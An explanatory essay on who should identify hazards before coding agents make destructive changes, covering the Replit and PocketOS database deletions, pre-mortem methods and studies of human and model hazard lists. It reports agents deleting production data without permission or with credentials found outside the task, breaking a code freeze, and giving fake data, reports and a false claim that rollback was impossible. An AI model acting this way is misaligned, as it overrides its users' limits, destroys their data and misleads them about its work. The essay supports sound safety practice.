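# Who should define the hazards when people and coding agents plan a change

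## What a coding agent can destroy, and where people can stop it

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model with tools that let it read a codebase, edit files and run commands. When a developer types a request, the model responds with a tool call, such as opening a file. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the output to the model, which then issues the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that this loop can run for hundreds of rounds in a session, with the developer's privileges on the machine. The agent can therefore delete roughly whatever the developer can.

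Many of these products have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and writes a plan but changes nothing until a person approves it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the usual process. The agent reads the files around the requested feature, searches for their dependencies and runs terminal commands to trace how data flows. It then drafts a plan of which files to modify and how. The developer can send the draft back for revision before letting the agent change the code.

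Before that approval, someone has to identify what could go wrong. The developers could do it, since they know the business and its history. The model could also do it, since it can read far more of the code than they have time to read. Or both could do it separately and compare results. Which arrangement works best depends largely on how agents come to destroy things.

### Hazards and destructive actions

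A destructive action is a command or edit that deletes or overwrites something that is impossible or very hard to restore. A hazard is a condition that could turn a planned change into a loss, such as a staging credential that also works in production. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is a copy for trying out changes. We need both terms because the same command can be harmless or ruinous depending on a condition that isn't visible in the command. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an example. A junction is a directory entry that leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk. Deleting a folder is routine, but a junction inside it is a hazard because the deletion can also remove files in the folder it leads to.

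*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 safety failures, confirmed by hand after a search of 16,586 entries in the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Of these failures, 134 involved destructive operations, 170 involved data loss, and 326 were rated high or critical in severity. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code produced over 23 days. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% concerned deletion and 44% concerned writes, such as replacing real content with generated data. Of the reports that made clear whether the victim could recover the affected data, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it. People file reports when something has gone badly, so neither collection gives a rate per session, but both give a fair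 picture of what the damage looks like.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, examined 72 incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker in 62 of them. In those 62, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with the live site. This gives some hope of preventing losses with a list, because a person or a model could in principle have written down such hazards beforehand.

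### Named, kept, enforced

A hazard list can stop a destructive action only if someone has included the relevant hazard, the hazard remains in the plan that a person approves, and something enforces that part of the plan when the agent reaches the command.

A useful warning names both the condition and its consequence, as in "the tests drop tables in the database that the live site uses." "Be careful with production" gives an agent almost no information. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this difference matters when they rebuilt reported incidents offline, ran agents on them, and attached various notes to the output of each tool call. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm remained when the note restated a rule or gave the fact without the consequence. With a note of the same length that did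 not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. These warnings appeared after every tool output, though, whereas a list written during planning may be far back in the agent's context by the time it reaches the dangerous step.

That is one reason to treat survival as a separate condition. A hazard can drop out when the agent turns a list into a plan, or at a later stage. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user's instruction was missing from the agent's context (the text available to the model) after the harness compacted a long session. In 38, the agent ignored an instruction. A better plan document would do little to prevent those 38 cases. They lacked enforcement, such as a permission gate, a check outside the agent that allows, blocks or refers a proposed command before it takes effect. Separate credentials and delayed deletion can serve a similar purpose.

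### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was making an app with the agent of Replit, a browser-based programming service. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he posted with delight about it in the first week, but later complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his standing order, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission."

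On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the production database during this freeze. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* includes a chat message in which the agent reported running `npm run db:push` without permission. A script with that name usually applies the table definitions in the code to a database. By Fortune's count, the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but on 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked. A day later he tried to freeze the code again, and by his account the agent broke the freeze within seconds.

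The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results deserves little weight, because models produce plausible text when asked afterwards for their reasons, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his acknowledgement to 20 July and reports his remark that the agent lacked the proper internal documentation, which may explain its false claim about recovery.

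Lemkin had certainly banned code changes during the freeze, though how often he repeated the ban is less clear. According to SaaStr's own account, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. But The Register quotes his "eleven times in ALL CAPS" remark just after describing an invented database of 4,000 fictional people, so those warnings may have been about the database. Either way, nothing enforced the ban. SaaStr calls a true code freeze "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Replit also had no planning-only mode at the time, so there was no approved plan to carry the ban forward. Masad promised such a mode afterwards.

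The case is usually described as a failure of enforcement, which seems right but incomplete, because there was also a hazard that SaaStr had not identified. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production at the time, and SaaStr concedes that it never thought this was possible. Its people had forbidden an action without knowing what made it so damaging.

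Wang and colleagues tested that condition in a repository under a code freeze, where the agent has to fix a bug and the test suite uses the production database. A control version differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The test differs from the Replit incident because the harmful step is a test run, not the command that the Replit agent reported. It still suggests how a ban on changes can fail to prevent damage, since running the tests does not look like a change. Someone who knew about the shared database could have separated testing from production before the work began, as Replit did afterwards.

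### PocketOS, April 2026

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes what happened to Jer Crane's company PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane wrote it about a day after the event, before anyone had recovered the data.

On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The deletion needed an API token, a string that authorises calls to the provider's programming interface, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it also authorised deleting volumes. The agent made one call, with no confirmation step. Nine seconds later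 the production database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume. The newest other backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The outcome was better than his post suggests. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both sides had confirmed the recovery by 30 April.

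Crane argues that the agent broke explicit safety rules, and he prints its written "confession" as proof. The confession quotes an instruction never to guess and a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The second rule did not literally cover what happened, because git is the tool that keeps the history of source code, and the agent made a call to a hosting provider. The first rule did apply, but it is so broad that it applies to nearly everything, and neither rule mentioned the token, the volume or the backups.

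Crane writes that "we had no idea" how much the token could access, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had anyone known. He calls the location of the backups a fact buried in Railway's documentation, which suggests that he learned it too late, though he does not quite say so. Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest access possible, but adds that narrower kinds existed and that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane maintains that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens at all. Whether a safer token was available matters for blame, but in either case the hazard was real and PocketOS had not identified it.

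Crane also doesn't describe an approved plan, and he mentions Cursor's plan mode only to criticise its marketing. Railway's programming interface also lacked enforcement. It deleted volumes at once, while the dashboard waited 48 hours. Railway has since added the delay to the interface. If the delay had been there in April, it would have protected the volume even though nobody had thought about the token. Enforcing a rule on every deletion of a given kind can therefore protect against a hazard missing from the list, at least when the command is recognisably a deletion. In the rebuilt Replit case the command was a test run, so a rule about deletions would probably have let it through.

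In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compare these two cases with a third, from February 2026, in which an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, a command that tears down cloud infrastructure, and deleted a production database and its automated snapshots. They observe that in all three cases the instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer it could not reach saved the data. Newer models still make such mistakes. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Across all the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs.

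### Three ways to write the list

An invented example makes the choice of workflow concrete. A small company runs a booking service for guesthouses. Its developers ask a coding agent to drop an unused column from the bookings table and to purge inactive accounts, both in the staging database. It sounds like a safe afternoon's work, but there are four hazards around it:

- The finance team's monthly report, a spreadsheet outside the repository, still reads the "unused" column. It reads it from staging, because nobody wanted the report to slow down the live site.
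- A cascade rule in the table definitions makes the database delete an account's bookings whenever it deletes the account.
- The password in the staging configuration also opens the production database.
- The production backups sit on the same volume as the production data, a detail that appears only in the hosting provider's documentation.

In a human-first workflow, people list the hazards before the model has seen the code or offered any risks, and the model then adds to their list. People will probably list the finance report, since somebody at the company opens that spreadsheet every month. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that some constraints exist only "in someone's head", where a model can't find them by reading the repository. In a model-first workflow, the model reads the code and proposes hazards, and people review its list. This makes the cascade rule more likely to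 be listed, because it is in the table definitions. With independent lists, people and the model each write a list without seeing the other's, and the developers then merge the two. A list's coverage is the share of the real hazards that it contains, so a merged list containing only the finance report and the cascade rule would have a coverage of one half.

The order in which people and the model list hazards may matter because of anchoring, the influence of a first answer or list on later judgments. Suppose the model's list opens with several ways the change could lock the bookings table. Developers who read it first may add one more way to lock a table and never think of the spreadsheet. A person's list can also influence the model if the model reads it before writing its own, which is called reverse anchoring.

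Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, is a different problem and takes two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when developers approve the purge because the model's list did not mention finance. A commission error is following the machine when it is wrong, as when they let the agent drop the column because the model's output wrongly described it as unused. Model-first review looks the most exposed to both errors, though evidence is needed to show how much.

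The shared password is harder to catch in all three workflows. It is labeled "staging" in the file, and the developers and the model both rely on that label. This is a shared blind spot, a hazard that person and model both miss for the same reason, so keeping the lists separate does not help. To find it, someone would have to try the password against production or ask whoever issued it.

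## Writing the human list before the model sees the code

Asking who issued a password takes a minute, and people can do it before an agent opens any files, but thinking of the question is hard. A team can find such questions early by running a pre-mortem, in which it assumes its plan has failed and writes down why. In a human-first workflow, this session produces the first list of hazards, which contains only what people know, suspect or find out for themselves.

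### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise because people with doubts about a project are often reluctant to voice them while everyone else is busy planning it. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes alone, putting down every reason they can think of, including the ones they would normally be too tactful to mention.
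4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the round continues until the leader has a record of them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of his examples, a team was preparing to give military air-campaign planners a set of advanced algorithms. One member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field, where users needed quick results. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room had known both facts all along, but neither was in the plan.

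Contractors at Savannah River, a US Department of Energy site, began using premortems soon after Klein's article appeared. Their association, the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), later published *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, which rules out all talking while people write, because otherwise the most vocal people set the direction and the rest follow. The silence can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator ends it when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at the same time. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to question what the team takes for granted.

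An older version, the US National Weather Service handout *The Pre-Mortem*, is much quicker. Based on Klein's 2003 book, it allows three minutes for the writing and about an hour for the whole exercise. The team then deals with the two or three items of greatest concern and leaves the others for another meeting. Leaving them for later is a poor fit for a change that deletes data, since the fourth hazard on the list can destroy the database as easily as the first. The team needs to address anything that could cause a permanent loss before the agent starts.

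### Adapting it to a code change

The briefing needs the most care. Klein's session starts from a plan, but a coding agent usually writes the plan itself after reading the code. If the team starts by discussing that plan, the humans are no longer going first. Someone should instead brief the team from the original request, explaining what the agent will change, in which system, with whose credentials, and what the team will do next if the change works.

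People who write the list first can't include hazards that come from steps they haven't seen. If the agent later runs a test suite that wipes tables, for example, nobody will have considered it, so the team has to check for hazards again once a plan exists. Many repositories have already been open to an agent for months. Their teams can't keep the model from seeing the code first, but they can still write the list before asking the model about the change.

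Who attends probably matters as much as the procedure. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reviews a study by Faily, Parkin and Lyle in which people without an IT background could easily contribute to a pre-mortem on cybersecurity. For a database change, the useful people to invite are someone from finance, someone who deals with customers or lawyers, and whoever set up the hosting. In a small company, two people and a phone call may cover all of these roles.

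Free writing will leave gaps, so a second round with prompts makes sense. Open University Business School's *The pre-mortem mindset* offers managers five short questions, among them what data they are trusting without verifying it and which dependency could break under pressure. A version for code changes can keep Klein's past tense:

- Data: Which records did we lose that nobody meant to delete? Did anyone have a duty to keep them?
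- Credentials: The agent reached a system that we thought it couldn't. Which password or token let it in, who issued it, and what else does it open?
- Backups: We tried to restore the data and couldn't. Where were the backups, who was able to delete them, and when did anyone last restore from one?
- Dependents: Somebody outside the team rang on Monday because their work had stopped. What were they reading from our system?
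- Reversibility: We ran the undo step and it did not bring everything back. What was missing?

This wording is untested. It seems wise to hold back the five questions until people have finished writing freely, because the questions are themselves a first list and could anchor what people write. EFCOG also recommends holding the open session first and a guided review of each project activity later. Many of the answers will be "I don't know", and those belong on the list too, each with the name of a person who will find out.

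Nobody will do this for every change. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), part of a collection of reusable instructions for AI agents, advises against the exercise when a decision is trivial or fully reversible. But a destructive task can look both trivial and reversible. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in staging when it deleted the production volume. A better test for whether to hold a session is what the agent could reach and delete with the credentials available to it, however small the request.

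### What the experiments measured

A pre-mortem might lead a team to list more reasons the plan could fail, become less confident in it, or find more of the real hazards. The last effect matters most before a destructive change, but it has the least evidence.

The best-known number about pre-mortems describes an increase in the number of reasons people give, though people usually quote it as an increase in accuracy. Klein credits a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington with showing that people who treat an event as already past are 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Collins, in *The premortem*, compares that claim with the study, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality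 of the reasons, so their results don't support the word "correctly". The mistake has spread to EFCOG, which cites an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks, and to a clinical paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, which gives the figure as a gain in accuracy.

Even the gain in quantity depends on what the pre-mortem is compared with. Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared it with imagining a worst-case scenario. The number of reasons did not differ significantly among 72 people evaluating their own group's plan for an engineering task, but the pre-mortem produced more among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan. Dickinson describes an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors from a large accounting firm, in which the pre-mortem produced more fraud risks, and of higher quality,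 than ordinary brainstorming.

The evidence on confidence is more consistent. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for responding to H1N1 flu. The students did a pre-mortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or served as a control group. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students wrote down solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. A development team should be a little wary of that recovery, because writing "restore from backup" beside a hazard is reassuring even if no backup exists.

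Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who read a university's plan to make everyone change their email passwords after a possible breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for developers who work alone, but the sample was small and the measure was again confidence. Developers working alone also miss the hazards that colleagues in other departments, such as finance, might add.

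A pre-mortem can lower people's confidence without leading them to act. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 people, who made sports predictions, pursued a health goal or solved anagrams. Some did a pre-mortem, imagining a bad result and listing at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or imagined nothing. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

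The participants were individuals judging their own performance, so the finding may not carry over to a team reviewing a database change, though it is easy to picture the same pattern there. "The agent ignored its instructions" is a plausible reason for a disaster, but it gives the team nothing to look up. A more specific reason, such as "The agent found a password that opened production", gives them a password to check.

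Gallop's experiment in *How to Catch a Black Swan* comes closest to testing whether a pre-mortem finds real hazards. It gave 101 experienced project managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. About half the participants used a pre-mortem and the rest brainstormed. The scenario came from a historical case, so a panel of senior academics could check whether each team had named the unlikely but serious risks that the original project had missed. The panel did not know which technique a team had used. The pre-mortem teams did better at this and also listed more "quality" risks, which the panel defined as those scoring above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

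The match with history is the more useful result. A shared password is not a creative idea, and it may not seem plausible to anyone reading a file labelled "staging". But this is one scenario, and it doesn't isolate what helped. In Klein's procedure people write alone before they talk, so some of the advantage may come from writing alone rather than from imagining failure.

Field records are harder to interpret. EFCOG analysed 39 pre-mortems at Savannah River, which produced 1,232 risks, or about 32 each. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' formal registers, 313 (74%) came from a pre-mortem and the rest from later guided reviews. About the same proportion of risks from the later reviews were serious, so the pre-mortems had missed some important ones. Finding 74% is a good result for half a day's work, but that is a share of the risks somebody eventually wrote down, and the real total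 could be much larger.

*Premortem light* reports a field experiment in which 52 army cadets worked in teams through six exercises under time pressure. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the exercises and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, fixated less on one approach and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. Product on Purpose finds no strong evidence that pre-mortems improve final outcomes, and this experiment is at most a partial exception. None of these studies tested whether a pre-mortem prevents destructive actions by coding agents.

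### What people know and what they leave out

The case for asking people first depends more on where the information is than on these experiments. A legal hold, an instruction to preserve records for a lawsuit or investigation, usually arrives as a letter or email to a manager. Another team's spreadsheet may connect directly to the database without appearing in any repository file. The location of the backups may appear only in a hosting account's settings or the provider's documentation. These are the constraints that, as a practitioner told Felder and colleagues, are in someone's head, or at least somewhere the agent isn't looking.

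Often only one person knows about a hazard, and that person may not be the developer typing the request. Sometimes nobody in the company knows, as with SaaStr's shared database and PocketOS's token. In those cases, a pre-mortem question about backups or credentials can at best prompt someone to check.

Even a well-qualified team using a structured method misses many hazards. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two teams of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and gave both the same diagram of the service's tasks. One team spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators ask at each step what would happen if something departed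 from normal practice. The other spent six hours on Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), in which the team works out how each step could fail and rates each failure for likelihood and severity.

SWIFT produced 61 risks and HFMEA produced 72. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, only 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list, and 11 more had a partial match. The HFMEA team identified 12 hazards that had its highest rating and needed further analysis, and none of them had a full match on the SWIFT list. Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap that about 190 risks may exist in total. If that is right, SWIFT found 32% of them and HFMEA found 38%.

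The teams differed in method and time as well as membership, so the small overlap between their findings can't be attributed to membership alone. But Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shebl and colleagues, in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and again had few risks in common.

Both teams missed most of the risks that arise when patients cross from one organisation to another, for example in communication with their family doctors. Investigations of past incidents and interviews with staff had indicated that these risks were the most serious. The diagram covered only the steps under the service's own control, and the teams kept to those steps. Someone in the HFMEA session asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the group set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure, and it never reached the final list. Neither team mentioned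 hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood.

In a code change, the repository can easily become that diagram. Developers who work file by file will tend to miss a spreadsheet in the finance department for much the same reason the pharmacists missed the family doctors. The five prompts carry a similar risk, since people may set aside an item that fits none of them and forget it. The person keeping the list should write down every item, even those that seem out of scope, and let the team decide later.

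A team also cannot judge its coverage of the hazards by how the session felt. Nine of the ten participants in the London study thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care.

### A model's list as material for the session

Klein argues that a pre-mortem meeting does more than produce a list. He says it tempers the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are overinvested in a project, makes those who point out a weakness feel valued, lets their colleagues learn from them, and leaves the team quicker to notice early signs of trouble. If he is right, a model's list can't replace the meeting, even though people miss so much, because the people reading it haven't done the thinking that produces those effects.

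One reply is that a model can still suggest ways the plan could fail. *The pre-mortem*, an online lesson from 2026, points out that a model lacks the reluctance that Klein set out to overcome. A user can tell it that the plan has failed and ask it to explain how. The lesson recommends treating its answers as hypotheses to weigh against one's own knowledge, and warns that any likelihoods the model gives are invented.

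That seems a sensible use, and it doesn't conflict with Klein's argument as long as people still hold the session. In a human-first workflow, the model contributes after everyone has read out their own reasons. But this solves only part of the problem. The laptop issue stayed out of the air-campaign plan because people were reluctant to raise it, whereas the problem at PocketOS was ignorance. A model will readily suggest that some accounts might be subject to a legal hold, but it can't identify which ones unless someone has given it the lawyer's letter. Product on Purpose acknowledges that its evidence comes entirely from sessions among people, so the benefits of running a pre-mortem with an AI agent are an extrapolation.

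### The guesthouse company's list

Suppose the guesthouse company holds a half-hour session before its agent drops the column and purges the inactive accounts. Two developers, the founder, and a colleague from finance attend. One developer briefs the others based on the request and mentions that, if the script works in staging, the company will run it in production next week. This reminds the founder of a dispute with a former guesthouse owner, whose account is among the inactive ones.

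The team ends up with six hazards. Each entry names the condition and its consequence, because warnings in that form reduced harm the most in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

| Hazard and consequence | How it got onto the list |
| --- | --- |
| Production shares the staging credentials, so the purge could delete live customer data. | Nobody could answer the credentials prompt. A developer asked the contractor who had set up staging, and he had reused the production password. |
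| A finance export reads the "unused" column, so dropping it breaks the monthly report. | The finance colleague wrote it down in the first minute. |
| The production backups sit on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume destroys both. | The backups prompt sent a developer to the hosting provider's documentation. |
| Some inactive accounts are under legal hold, so purging them in production would destroy records that the company must keep. | The founder had the lawyer's letter. |
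| A cascade rule deletes an account's bookings along with the account, so the purge would also remove booking history. | A developer remembered deleting a test account and losing its bookings. |
| The migration cannot be reversed, because adding the column again creates an empty one. | Both developers wrote it down when they reached the reversibility prompt. |

A migration is a script that changes a database's structure, and many migrations come with a second script that undoes the change. If a migration drops a column, the undo script restores the column but not the values that were in it, so having an undo script can make a permanent loss look reversible.

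Some of the entries are worse in combination. Losing the accounts in staging might only be a nuisance. With the shared password, the same purge could reach the accounts under legal hold a week before anyone had planned to touch production. If the agent then deleted the volume while trying to fix its mistake, the backups would be lost too. A team that goes through the table one row at a time could rate each of these as unlikely and miss how one leads to the next. It helps to ask, for each entry, which of the others would make it worse.

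This invented team probably did better than a real one would. It found two of its six hazards only because somebody asked a question after the session, and it would not have found the shared password if the contractor had not replied. The cascade rule is on the list because a developer happened to remember an accident. Nobody opened the table definitions during the session, so if deleting an account also deletes its invoices or messages, that hazard is not on the list.

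## Asking the model to propose the hazards

Nobody at the guesthouse company opened the table definitions, but a coding agent can read all of them in a minute or two. That is the main appeal of a model-first workflow. The quality of the hazard list still depends on the agent's instructions and on how much of the danger is visible in the files.

### A pre-mortem for an agent

The usual procedure adapts Klein's exercise. In the prompt, the developer tells the agent that the change has already failed. The agent reads the code without editing it and lists the causes, with the files that support each one. Developers share prompts like this as "skills", text files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

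*Pre-Mortem*, a skill by the developer parcadei, has the agent first collect anything that looks risky. The agent then reads the 20 lines on either side of each finding, looks for a fallback, and checks whether the problem is in scope and whether the code is only for development. For each threat that remains, it must give the file and line and name the safeguard it looked for and didn't find. The user then decides whether to accept the risks, add safeguards to the plan or look into them further. The skill calls for a quick version before the agent leaves plan mode and a deeper one before it starts the work.

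According to a mirrored copy of parcadei's skill, the agent is allowed to read and search files, keep a to-do list, ask the user questions and start subagents. The skill lists no tool for editing files or running shell commands, although a subagent may have its own tools. It would be safer to also give the agent a copy of the repository without working database passwords. The agent needs the names of the secrets to notice that two systems might share one, but not their values.

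*Think-Premortem* starts several agents in parallel and assigns each a different class of failure, such as technical faults, undetected failures, or irreversible steps. The agents can't see each other's answers, so none of them anchors on another's first idea. Another agent looks for failures outside those classes. The skill has one mode for a plan and another for an imagined disaster in an existing system. One of its sample disasters is a design defect that destroyed the production database. In the second mode, the agents have to point to specific code or configuration.

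A model's list of hazards is much easier to review when each hazard must come with evidence. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) argues that medical-device engineers need a link from each model-written hazard to its source, because otherwise they can't easily check the hazard, defend it in an audit or update it when the device changes. The paper treats every hazard as a candidate until an expert has inspected the evidence.

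However, a strict evidence rule can remove real hazards. Under parcadei's rule, if any check on a finding comes back "no" or "unknown", the agent must not report it as a clear threat. But an agent typically can't tell from the files whether a staging password opens production. The check for development-only code could also lead the agent to dismiss anything in a test folder, and in the Replit case that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the tests wiped production. The skill has a category for concerns that nobody wants to raise, which needs no file reference, but it doesn't direct unconfirmed findings there.

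A prompt can avoid this by asking for suspicions separately. For the guesthouse company, it might read:

> It is three weeks from now. We dropped the column and purged the inactive accounts, and permanently lost data we needed. Read the repository without changing anything and explain how this happened. For each cause, give the condition, its consequence, and the file and line that show it. Then list anything you suspect but can't confirm from the files, and say who or what could confirm it.

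This wording is as untested as the five prompts for people.

### How good the lists are

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 hazard analyses written by certified safety engineers for real vehicle projects. All of them concern one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. The model receives the malfunction and a description of the situation, including the manoeuvre, road, weather and speeds. It writes what would happen, what harm would follow and who would be at risk. It also rates how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well the driver could control it. A table in the safety standard ISO 26262 converts these three ratings into a risk class.

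Wu and colleagues tested nine models. Another model scored their answers against the engineers' versions on a scale from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed closely with experts' scores on a sample of 180. When the prompt included three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk. But the best score for the chain of events leading to the hazard, and for tying that chain to the situation, was 0.20. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally do well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.20.

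The models also assigned risk classes poorly. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare classes as much as common ones. A few simple rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of safety-relevant cases they wrongly put in the lowest class, which calls for no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%. If coding agents are similar, a team shouldn't skip a hazard because the model rated it "low".

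Models also often left out details of the situation that affect the risk. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. The example may be a little unfair, since the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope. If the model never received that detail, the engineers knew more than the input contained, and a coding agent that has only the repository often has the same problem.

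SAFARI does not measure coverage, though, because every case names the malfunction. For the guesthouse company, that would be like telling the model that the staging password also works in production and asking what could happen next, whereas a planning agent has to discover the shared password first.

*HARNESS* (2025) comes closer, since it produces hazard reports from plans for work at US Department of Energy sites. GPT-4 graded 20 of the reports against their work plans and gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy, but 3 for both completeness and specificity. The reports covered the major hazards but missed some that were particular to a facility. Twenty reports graded by one older model is thin evidence, but it is plausible that a model's list of hazards would be mostly accurate and omit local ones.

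Earlier work provides even less evidence. Wu and colleagues cite several attempts to use language models in safety engineering, which they describe as promising but mostly limited to single cases or systems. One is a 2025 case study by Qi and colleagues that used ChatGPT for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared the reasons students and GPT-4 gave for the same plan's failure. Their comparison addresses a similar question to ours, but it was a qualitative case study and wasn't designed to measure what share of the real hazards either list contained.

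A tool can make some omissions less likely by controlling the structure of the list. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates four blank entries for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of 21 principles for safe analysis and all 8 principles for governing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and 3. This was a lenient test, because the tool's instructions already contained the principles and a text search counted the matches. The blank entries are still easy to reuse. For the purge, the agent would have to consider what happens if it never runs, if it deletes the wrong accounts, if it runs before the backup, and if it stops halfway.

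### Whether foresight changes what the agent does

An agent could write a good list of hazards and then ignore it, but there is some reason to want hazards identified early. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. The median window for recovering from the error was a single step, so waiting for a visible sign would usually have been too late.

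*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether looking ahead improves a plan. Six models wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, and the plans were run in a simulated kitchen. The simulator recorded latent failures, in which every step succeeds but the result is bad. An example is slicing raw chicken on a board and then using the same unwashed board for salad. Some of these failures are irreversible, like this one, where no later step can remove the bacteria. A kitchen is a reasonable stand-in for a database, since a command that drops the wrong column also finishes without an error.

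In the main experiment, "counterfactual foresight", the prompt told the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. For Claude Opus 4.6, irreversible failures fell from 1.03 to 0.26 per plan, and the number of plans containing any fell from 28 to 16 out of 100. For GPT-5.4, irreversible failures fell from 0.55 to 0.30 per plan, and the number of plans containing any fell from 24 to 14. The weaker models improved much less, and with Qwen 3.5 27B the number of plans containing an irreversible failure rose from 34 to 37.

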